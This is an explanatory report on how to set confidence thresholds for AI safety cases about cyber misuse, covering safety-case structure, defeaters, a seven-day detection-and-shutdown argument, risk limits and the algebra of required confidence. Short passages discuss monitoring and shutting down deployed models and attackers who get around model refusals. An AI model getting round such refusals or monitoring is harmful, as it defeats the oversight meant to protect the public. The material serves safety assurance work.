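# Setting confidence thresholds for safety cases about AI misuse and cyber harm

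## Safety cases and what confidence in them means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Car makers, healthcare bodies and the people responsible for the safety of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Around 2024, interest spread to companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, set up a research programme on them.

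A developer who tests a model for hacking skill, finds little and releases it relies on an unstated argument that the tests resembled real attacks, that the testers got the model to do its best, and that whatever they left out matters less. A safety case sets out that argument step by step so that others can challenge it. Developers build the case, and assessors review it without rebuilding it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that assessors may also commission independent analyses.

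A safety case makes an unqualified top-level claim, for instance that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can be certain of such a claim, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough, but first they need to know exactly what they would be confident of.

### How a case fits together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which names the main parts of a safety case. Claims are statements about the world. Those near the top, such as "the system cannot help cyberattackers", are too vague to check directly. Further down, claims get more specific until evidence can settle them, such as the claim that the system scored below a given baseline on a given set of tasks. A claim that rests directly on evidence is called a leaf claim. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical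 proof, an expert's opinion or an audit record.

Arguments are the steps that join these together. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, as when a developer argues that a model can't discover vulnerabilities in general because it failed a test of vulnerability discovery. A safety case depends heavily on its substitution steps. Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured" (the testers ran this suite and got this score) from "something useful" (the model cannot help a novice break into a power company), and people can agree completely about the measurement while disagreeing about what it means.

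Most steps also need a side-claim, a stated assumption that makes the step valid. If an author splits "no dangerous attack is possible" into ten subclaims about ten attacks, the split works only if the list is complete, and completeness is the side-claim. The logic of a step is then

(side-claim AND all subclaims) implies parent claim.

Formally, the side-claim is another premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate from the subclaims because most of the remaining doubt is often about such conditions, and they are easy to overlook when listed among the subclaims.

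A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Suppose a case claims that a model cannot break into realistic networks, and the evidence is its low score on a hacking test. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as another laboratory getting the same model to break into such a network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug in the scoring script that marked correct solutions wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as test tasks that are very different from the work of real attackers. The safety case lists defeaters next to the claims they cast doubt on.

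### Inability and safeguards

Developers can make different kinds of argument that a model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot give attackers meaningful help even without safeguards. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the system could help attackers but shows that refusals, monitoring, account bans or access limits keep misuse low. Goemans and colleagues classify this as a "control" argument. They also list trustworthiness arguments, in which the developer claims that a system could do harm but will consistently behave well.

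The main source of doubt depends on which argument the safety case uses. With an inability argument, the main worry is that the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. With a safeguard argument, the tests of the model may be fine, and the worry is how hard attackers will try to get past the safeguards and whether anyone will notice when they succeed. Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because it is the simplest and best understood argument, although it is much harder to sustain for the models of 2026.

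### A template for cyber misuse

The claim that their template has to establish, labelled C1.1, is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In a full safety case it would sit beside similar claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about loss of control. The authors split it in two:

- C2.1: the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. Uplift is the extra harm attackers can do with the system compared with what they could do without it.
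- C2.2: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning new AI-enabled forms that do not resemble known ones.

A side-claim holds that the two cover every cyberattack that matters. Since "novel" just means "not conventional", the authors leave it as an assumption.

The developer supports C2.1 with tests. It first writes down risk models, each specifying an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system unable to help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to be dangerous at harder ones. It then uses proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string hidden in a target system. The results must show that the system does not raise the non-expert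 to a higher tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The case must also include evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

None of this works for C2.2, because developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template relies instead on what the developer will do after release. It requires three things: evidence of adequate monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case in response to what monitoring finds, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Half of this "inability" case is therefore about detection and response, which makes it closer to a safeguard argument than its title suggests. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm may arrive faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives against shutting down a product. They add that nobody can effectively take an open-source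 system offline once copies are in circulation.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly under C2.2 with no argument connecting the two. The objection seems right, because a monitoring arrangement, a revision protocol and an emergency protocol do not establish "no risk" without an explanation of how fast each has to work and how much damage an attack can do in the meantime.

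### The seven-day fragment

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already built a partial argument that helps fill this gap. They invented all of its specific details to study confidence, so it does not describe any real developer's procedures, and they do not claim that it is a strong argument.

The central claim, C2.2.1, is that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the system offline takes at most 7 days. Below it are three subclaims and a side-claim:

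- C2.2.1.1: incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within 1 day.
- C2.2.1.2: the developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
- C2.2.1.3: the developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.
- W2.2.1 (the side-claim): these activities follow one another without delay.

One, five and one add up to seven, which leaves no slack. If the monitoring team takes a weekend to hand its findings to the people who revise the case, C2.2.1 can be false even though all three subclaims are true, so the case has to state the side-claim explicitly.

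Each subclaim has evidence under it, and each piece of evidence has its own side-claim. For the shutdown claim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test represents real conditions. A defeater, D2, challenges this step with evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. Another, D1, challenges the evidence for one-day detection. Barrett and colleagues think D1 would quite likely hold up, since attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone notices, and work to stay hidden. Three judgements of evidence, three side-claims about evidence and W2.2.1 make seven components to assess, which Barrett and colleagues later use as the inputs to their calculation on the fragment.

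A seven-day limit is useful only if seven days of damage is tolerable. A neighbouring part of the argument therefore starts from the claim that no historic novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and infers by substitution that no AI-enabled novel attack will do so over seven days either. The paper mentions that the argument considers only monetary harm, and readers can find defeaters of their own. The historical losses are counted from detection, but the seven days in C2.2.1 include the day allowed for detecting the attack, so the historical figures leave out damage done before detection. The argument also, in practice, reduces the "no risk" of C2.2 to "no loss above $1 billion".

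### Risk in the claim, confidence in the claim

That billion-dollar line is a risk threshold, and it is part of the claim itself. A risk threshold is the most harm, or the highest probability of a given harm, that will be tolerated. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, so even in the plain wording of C1.1, the word "unacceptable" implies a probability. Goemans and colleagues kept their threshold qualitative because they did not think anyone could reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. They also treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question, to be settled outside the safety case by someone who has weighed the system's benefits.

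Confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, given the argument and the evidence. When the claim is also a probability, it is easy to confuse it with the confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues offer an analogy with weather forecasting. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow, and 1 in 20 of her past forecasts of sun was wrong. If that record is a fair guide to the future, she can say she is 95% confident in her forecast. The 95% describes her forecasting and the reasons behind it. She could also state her confidence in a forecast that is itself a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

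Engineers state both how reliable they claim a system is and how confident they are in that claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than "three nines", or 99.9%. The 99.9% is part of the claim, and the 95% is confidence in it. More testing might raise the 95% without changing the system's reliability.

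The forecaster has a long record of similar forecasts that came true or didn't. The author of an AI safety case has no comparable record of past releases, each with its own safety case, to show that cases like this one are right 19 times in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in this kind of case is a subjective judgement, not a measured frequency. The judgement can still be made carefully or carelessly, and they prefer a consensus reached by rational methods.

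A developer can also trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. High confidence in "The system poses no cyber risk" is hard to justify because the claim is very strong. The same evidence may support higher confidence in a weaker claim, such as "The probability of cyber misuse harm above $X billion is no more than Z%." Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that the deployed system will be safe as a function of the claim's strength and the confidence in it, but they don't specify the function. A requirement of "95% confidence" is therefore not well defined until someone specifies the claim.

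### Where a probability can enter

There are three routes by which a number can get into a safety case, and they call for different work.

In internal assessment, the claim itself includes a probability, which the evidence and reasoning below it must establish. Some nuclear safety cases, for example, state a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a safety function fails when it is called on). In the seven-day fragment, a developer could replace "detects every novel attack within 1 day" with "detects at least 90% of novel attacks within 1 day" (an illustrative figure), and would then need to provide evidence for the 90%.

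In external assessment, someone judges how strongly to believe the finished argument without changing the wording of its claims. They can judge the argument as a whole or rate its parts and combine the ratings. Barrett and colleagues do this with the fragment. Bloomfield and Rushby think an external figure is useful for comparing arguments or seeing where confidence is low, but when a decision needs an explicit probability of failure, they advise stating it inside the argument. They also think the two approaches can be combined, with chance events in the world (such as how many sensors fail on a mission) handled inside the argument and doubts about the quality of the evidence handled outside it.

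The third, indirect route is to comply with a standard that ties the required work to a level of risk. Developers can do this with ISO 26262 for automotive electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, and Feakins and colleagues still described the lack of one in 2026. AI developers therefore have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

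### Assurance 2.0 and the order of work

Barrett and colleagues assess their fragment with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building a safety case and judging confidence in it. They describe the method as having three stages.

The first is the positive case, which links evidence to the top-level claim by valid steps, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and gives reasons for believing the premises. In this method, an argument that does both is called sound. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. They aim for what epistemologists call indefeasible belief, which means that the people making the case have considered and countered the credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that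 could change the decision. They can still have some doubt, provided they have identified it and judged that it would not matter.

The next step is to look for doubts about the case, called defeaters. People who want to release a product are badly placed to find the flaws in their own argument for releasing it, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers, some from outside the company, to try to refute the case. Every defeater then needs an answer. Until someone resolves D2, the doubt about staff following the emergency protocol, the shutdown claim counts as unsupported, and so do the claims above it (C2.2.1, C2.2 and C1.1).

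The third stage covers residual doubts, which remain after investigation and which somebody must explicitly accept or refuse. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues treat D1 as a minor residual doubt about detection sometimes coming late. They state that if the doubt were significant and nobody could remove or mitigate it, the case would have failed.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby call for logical scrutiny first, then the examination of defeaters, "and only then" a quantitative assessment of the remaining uncertainty. This order is partly a response to problems with earlier methods. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and found, by slightly altering the proposers' own examples, that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were being used both to measure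 confidence in an argument and, implicitly, to check its logic, a task for which probability is poorly suited. For example, even if each of the fragment's three subclaims is given 99% confidence, the seven-day claim can still fail if the handover between teams takes two days, and no calculation from those three figures will reveal the problem.

A numerical assessment also sometimes exposes a weakness that leads a safety case's writers to revisit its logic. But *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby's own two-page outline of the method, describes the method's external probabilities as "fairly weak" and useful mainly for matching effort to risk. Such probabilities do not fit easily with a confidence threshold, the lowest confidence in the top-level claim at which a decision-maker will accept it, because a threshold needs a number that is meaningful on its own.

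## Working out how much confidence a cyber-risk claim needs

The confidence a decision-maker should demand depends on how much risk they will tolerate, how much risk remains if the safety case is right, and how much worse things get if it is wrong. Once someone has put numbers on these, simple algebra gives the required confidence. Choosing the numbers is much harder, and the people who want to release the system have reasons to choose numbers that favor release.

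### Replacing "unacceptable" with a harm, a probability and a period

The word "unacceptable" in the template's top-level claim can't be used in a calculation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a pattern for replacing it: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They contrast this risk threshold with two substitutes that are easier to apply. A capability threshold is a level of model skill at which the developer must add safeguards, and a compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Developers can measure computation easily and skill fairly well, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

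California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, define catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Under SB 53, the $1 billion must be property damage from a single incident. The definition contains no numerical probability, so a developer who adopts it still has to decide what probability is too high. It also fits cyber harm imperfectly. A ransomware attack on a hospital chain, for example, might cause large business losses but very little property damage.

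Companies' safety frameworks, which explain when a developer will add safeguards or hold a model back, give even less guidance. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers in July 2026. In OpenAI's framework (version 2, from April 2025), a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and build, without human help, zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. Google DeepMind's threshold (version 3.0, from September 2025) is based on outcomes. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic used to list cyber operations as a category of concern without setting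 a threshold, and dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

None of these includes a sum of money, a number of casualties, a probability or a time period. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would follow, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that the wording is a problem. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that several companies describe the uplift that worries them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that because these words have no agreed meaning, each developer has to use its own judgement.

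*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could have an unpublished internal figure, but an outside assessor can't use it.

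A capability threshold could still reflect a probability indirectly. In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, the company first decides how much risk it will accept, then models how a given AI skill could lead to real damage, and sets the capability threshold where the modelled risk would exceed the limit. If the company skips the first two steps, a model below the threshold might pose any amount of risk.

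Someone therefore has to choose the probability. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries mostly do this by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, and it has produced a widely shared figure of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly probabilities they accept range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, so an AI regulator who wanted to copy another industry would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

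Suppose a regulator decides that, over the 12 months after release, a system may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A real regulator might set several such limits, with lower probabilities for larger disasters. The developer would then need a separate claim for each limit, with its own required confidence.

### Incidents, years and baselines

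Small changes in the wording of a limit can greatly change what it permits. A limit on the damage from a single incident does not cover damage that accumulates across incidents. If criminals used a model to carry out 5,000 attacks in a year, each costing $1 million, they would do $5 billion of damage without any one incident approaching the billion-dollar limit. An annual limit on total damage would cover this case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have not settled the underlying question of how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker.

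The probability also needs a unit, such as per attempt or per year. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year with the model's help, and each has a 0.2% chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 86%. To keep the annual chance at 0.2%, the chance per attempt could be no higher than about two in a million. A developer who tests single attacks and reports a per-attempt risk of "0.2%" may therefore be describing a very dangerous model.

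Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, though they point out that it would miss slower harms. For example, an attacker could break into a power company in month 11 and do the damage in month 14. Limits also add up across releases. A developer that releases four models in a year, each with an allowance of 0.2 points, has roughly 0.8 points in total. American regulators of rocket launches faced the same issue with types of accident. They used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and when they merged the three, they set the combined limit at about the sum, 1 in 10,000.

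The choice between total and added risk matters even more because cybercrime is already common. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar attack in any year is 20% without the new model (another invented figure). No safety case could then show that the total probability is below 0.2%. A limit of 0.2 percentage points on the added probability makes sense, because it allows the total to rise from 20% to 20.2%.

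Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Measuring added risk requires a baseline, and developers can choose one that makes their added risk look small. The baseline could be the world without any current AI systems, with competitors' systems, or with the developer's own earlier models. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its release added almost no risk, given the other two, even if together they have equipped thousands of novices. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to, and Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. The regulator in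 the example should therefore specify the baseline as precisely as the billion-dollar figure.

### How likely the harm is if the claim is false

Suppose the developer claims that the release adds at most 0.1 percentage points, half of what the regulator allows. If that claim is false, the added probability could be 0.11 points or 50. The calculation therefore needs the average added probability across the ways the claim could be false, weighted by how likely each one is.

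If an inability claim is false because the testers missed something, a novice who finds the hidden ability can do a billion dollars of damage only if several other conditions hold. They must want to do harm, choose a target where that much damage is possible, and complete every stage of the attack without being stopped by the target's defenders or the developer's monitoring team. A false claim might therefore lead to disaster in only a small share of cases.

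The outlook is worse under a safeguard argument, because people who work to get around refusals are more likely than ordinary users to have a use for the help the model refuses to give. They can also share their method. The average should probably be higher than in the inability case, although there are no published data on billion-dollar AI-enabled attacks from which to estimate either average.

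An author making this estimate can easily count the same protection twice. For example, the claim may be false because detecting novel attacks takes a month, as defeater D1 in the seven-day fragment suggests. In that case, the author can't argue that the harm will be limited because the developer detects novel attacks within a day and takes the system offline within a week. An assessor should check that each protection would still work in the situations where the claim has failed.

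The people best placed to judge this average may not work for the developer. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many attackers there are, what they can do, what motivates them, and where society's defences are weak.

### Solving for confidence

Write T for the tolerable probability of harm, p for the probability in the developer's claim, q for the probability of harm if the claim is false, and c for confidence in the claim. With added risk, T, p and q are all increases over the baseline. The claim is true with probability c, in which case the probability of harm is at most p. It is false with probability 1 − c, and the probability of harm is then q. The overall probability of harm is therefore at most cp + (1 − c)q, and this must not exceed T:

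cp + (1 − c)q ≤ T

q − T ≤ c(q − p)

c ≥ (q − T)/(q − p)

The result holds when p ≤ T < q. If q were no higher than T, the risk would be tolerable even if the claim were false, so the regulator would not need any particular level of confidence in it. If p were higher than T, no amount of confidence would help, because even the risk the developer claims would be more than the regulator tolerates.

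The same result is easier to interpret as a limit on doubt:

1 − c ≤ (T − p)/(q − p)

The numerator is the risk the regulator tolerates minus the risk the developer claims. The denominator is how much higher the risk would be if the claim were false. In the example, T = 0.002 and p = 0.001, so the numerator is 0.001 and the required confidence depends on q.

| Probability of harm if the claim is false (q) | Confidence required | Doubt allowed |
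|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.021 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 11.1% |

In the top row, harm is certain if the claim is false. With a 20% baseline, the release could add at most 80 percentage points, but this only lowers the required confidence from 99.90% to 99.87%. If q is 0.1, the developer can have ten times as much doubt about the claim. At lower values of q, the required confidence soon falls to levels that sound ordinary.

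A developer who has reached 95% confidence therefore has a strong incentive to argue that q is about 2%. Suppose an assessor gives that argument a 90% chance of being right and thinks that harm is certain if it is wrong. The average value of q is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, and the required confidence goes back up to 99.1%. Even a modest chance that q is very high accounts for most of the average.

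A stronger claim allows more doubt, but never more than T/q. If the developer could show that the release adds no risk at all (p = 0), the allowed doubt when q = 1 would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A claim that repeats the regulator's limit (p = T) needs 100% confidence. The developer has to claim less risk than the regulator allows, because doubt about the claim uses up part of the allowance.

At 95% confidence with q = 1, the total probability of harm is 0.95p + 0.05, so even a claim of zero risk leaves a 5% chance of harm. That confidence level is therefore too low for any tolerable risk below 5%, unless someone can show that a false claim would often turn out harmless. Limits copied from other industries would require far more confidence. If T were one in a million and q were 0.1, doubt could not exceed one in 100,000, so the developer would need at least 99.999% confidence.

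### The worst case and less pessimistic ones

Safety engineers worked out a version of this calculation long before AI developers needed it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert judging a system's probability of failure on demand. In principle, the expert's beliefs form a curve that gives some weight to every possible failure probability, but few experts can describe such a curve. Many will say only that they are, for example, 99% sure the probability is below 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues ask which curve consistent with such a statement would be the worst.

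Let x be the expert's doubt and y the claimed limit. The worst curve puts all of the expert's confidence exactly at y, the highest value that the claim allows, and all of the doubt at 1, where the system is certain to fail. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With c = 1 − x, p = y and q = 1, this is the formula for the cyber claim, with the 12 months of deployment in place of the single demand. Bloomfield and colleagues were responding to an informal habit in real safety cases. An engineer who has to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 argues for 1 in 10,000 and assumes the extra factor of ten covers any remaining doubt. The bound partly supports this habit, but the engineer needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues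 doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

They also explain how to relax the bound. If someone could show that the claim was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the doubt would no longer have to be placed at 1, but they call such assumptions "harder to defend". The 99.0% row in the table uses this assumption, since 0.1 is 100 times the claimed 0.001. Lowering the required confidence from 99.9% to 99.0% therefore requires a separate argument, with its own evidence, about how wrong the claim could be.

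Their paper also shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. They model an expert's beliefs about the failure probability with a lognormal curve, which is lopsided, with a long tail towards high probabilities, and fix the most likely value at 0.003. The average is 0.004 with a narrow curve and 0.01 with a wide one. The wide curve gives the expert about 67% confidence that the probability is below 0.01, which in this case is just enough to meet a requirement of 0.01. Under the worst case, the expert would have to be certain.

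The authors then asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, yet their average failure probability was also 0.01. An average of 0.01 can therefore go with either 67% or 90% confidence, depending on how high the failure probability is in the bad cases.

Nobody has the data to draw the tail of such a curve for AI misuse, but there is some reason to expect a long one. When testers underestimate a model, they may do so by a wide margin, because a technique that brings out one hidden skill can bring out several. An assessor without a good argument about the tail should start from the 99.9% row of the table and require evidence before moving down it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep an important role, since much of the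 uncertainty comes from what people don't know about the system (*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*).

Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar formula, which they credit to a 2018 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their version, the overall risk is the risk given the assurance argument times the probability that the argument is correct, plus the risk without the argument times the probability that it is incorrect. The distinction between argument and claim matters because a claim can be true even though the argument for it is flawed, as when a developer runs poor tests on a model that is in fact harmless. If c is confidence in the argument, q should be the average risk when the argument fails, including the cases where the system turns out to be safe anyway. If c is confidence in the claim, q covers only the cases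 where the claim is false, and it will be higher. Taking c from one definition and q from the other will give the wrong answer.

### Weighing losses against benefits

Another way to set the level starts from what people stand to gain. Let B be the net benefit of releasing a system when the claim is true, and L the net loss from releasing it when the claim is false. Withholding the system counts as zero. The expected value of release is cB − (1 − c)L, and it is positive when

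c ≥ L/(L + B)

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. A 95% threshold means that a wrong release would do 19 times as much harm as a right one would do good, and a 99% threshold means the ratio is 99 to 1.

The rule suits decisions in which the same person takes the gains and the losses. Suppose a false claim means a 10% chance of a $10 billion attack, so that L is $1 billion. If the release is worth $100 million, the required confidence is about 91%. If it is worth $1 billion, the required confidence falls to 50%. The regulator's limit in the earlier example required 99.0% confidence for the same 10% chance of harm.

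In this example, the losses would fall on a power company's customers or a hospital's patients, who never agreed to the risk, while much of the gain would go to the developer. If liability and damage to its reputation would cost the developer only $50 million of the $1 billion, and it expects to earn $100 million, the rule applied to its own gains and losses requires just 33% confidence. A calculation for society has to include the full loss, but even then, a sum of gains and losses doesn't account for who bears them. Koessler and colleagues note that risk limits can reflect fairness as well as total welfare, and give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

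The benefit B is just as open to dispute. Maritime regulators, among the few who have done this sort of analysis systematically, used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefits to society. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. In cybersecurity, it would also miss the value to defenders, who can use the same skills to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. These are good reasons to think revenue is too low a figure, but they also let a developer who wants to release a model raise B with hard-to-check estimates until the required confidence drops below the confidence it already has.

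B also depends on what the developer would do if it did not release, so it should be measured against the best available alternative. If that alternative is to abandon the model, B might be a full year's benefit of $1 billion. More often the alternative is a few months of further testing or a release to a small group of customers. A three-month delay would lose about $250 million of that benefit, and with L still at $1 billion, the required confidence rises from 50% to 80%.

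The two rules can work together if the cost-based rule can only raise the requirement. Many industries already treat risk this way. If an activity's risk is above an upper limit, it may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. Below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended a companion principle, ACARP, under which operators should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that their claims are true. The industry had not adopted it by 2007.

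For an AI release, the regulator's limit would set the minimum confidence, and ACARP would require the developer to exceed it wherever more testing or outside review was worth the cost. Letting the release's benefits lower that minimum could count them twice, because a regulator who weighs costs and benefits when setting T has already loosened it to allow for them.

### Why 95% is not a standard

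Assurance 2.0 leaves the confidence threshold to whoever commissions or judges the case. Bloomfield and Rushby treat probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence. In their 2025 report they write that people set "some threshold that balances cost and confidence", often informally, if they state it at all. Their method allows less demanding thresholds for evidence and rigour when an item poses less risk, but the argument must still be logically sound.

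Barrett and colleagues use 95% confidence to illustrate the arithmetic, not as a recommended threshold. They ask how sure one would have to be of each component of the seven-day fragment if 95% were enough for the whole fragment. They describe 95% as "modestly high" and warn that it may easily be too low for high-risk safety cases. They also think that required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. This is consistent with the algebra, because a regulator will normally tolerate only a lower probability of a worse harm.

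For the billion-dollar example, 95% confidence would be enough only if a false claim led to harm at most about 2% of the time. That may be true of some narrow claims that a weak model can't do something, but it would be hard to show for a system that everyone accepts is good at hacking.

### Who should set the level, and when

Setting the tolerable risk means judging how much risk other people should have to accept, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to do this. Until regulators act, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds themselves and use them to help set capability thresholds. Every release already involves accepting some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. A written limit also helps outsiders hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues point out that people can see standards weaken only if those standards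 were explicit to begin with.

The limit should be set before anyone knows how the model performed. A company that has just spent heavily on training a model will find it easy to decide that whatever risk the tests reveal is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give avoiding this motivated reasoning as one of their main arguments for setting thresholds in advance. When AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, they propose estimating the baseline risk first, then setting the limit, and only then estimating what the new model adds.

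Once T is fixed, a developer can still produce low estimates of p and q or a high estimate of c. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds create an incentive to skew estimates in this way. They suggest bringing in more assessors, including outsiders, and having different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one person can easily skew the overall estimate. A regulator can also check the estimates itself.

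The required confidence depends heavily on q, so the parties should agree on q, or at least on who will estimate it and how, before they see the test results. Otherwise a developer who ends up with 95% confidence can work backwards to the value of q that makes 95% sufficient.

Later evidence can justify changing p, q and c. If criminals are found to be using the model in unexpected ways, q may rise, and a system that passed in January may fail in June even though the regulator's limit has not changed. The body that set the limit should change it only when it decides that society will tolerate more or less harm, and gives its reasons.

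Estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform release decisions without determining them, with capability thresholds as the main basis. A company that exceeds its risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then have the power to veto the release, or it might have to run further tests. The same caution applies to a confidence threshold, because a required confidence of 99.0% is only as reliable as the estimates of p and q behind it. An assessor should ask to see the calculation repeated with less favourable values, and treat a case that passes only with q at 2% very differently from one that still passes with q at 50%.

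## Whether failure targets from industrial safety standards can set the level

Engineers in aviation, car-making and the process industries have worked for decades with published limits on how often a safety system may fail. Some of these limits can help a developer who has to choose a tolerable risk or a required confidence for parts of a cyber safety case. However, none of them is a confidence threshold, and several change their meaning when applied to a language model rather than a pressurised tank.

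### What the figures measure

The most widely copied scheme comes from IEC 61508, an international standard from 1998 for electronic and programmable safety systems. It covers safety functions, each of which detects a particular danger and brings the equipment back to a safe state, as when a sensor and a controller close a valve before a tank bursts. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable failure. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges below, where 10⁻² means 1 in 100.

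| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column is for functions needed less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown. A PFD of 0.005 means that the function fails one time in 200 when it is needed. The right-hand column is for functions needed at least once a year and for those that run continuously, such as many railway signalling functions. This column shows how often the function fails dangerously, whether or not it is needed at the time.

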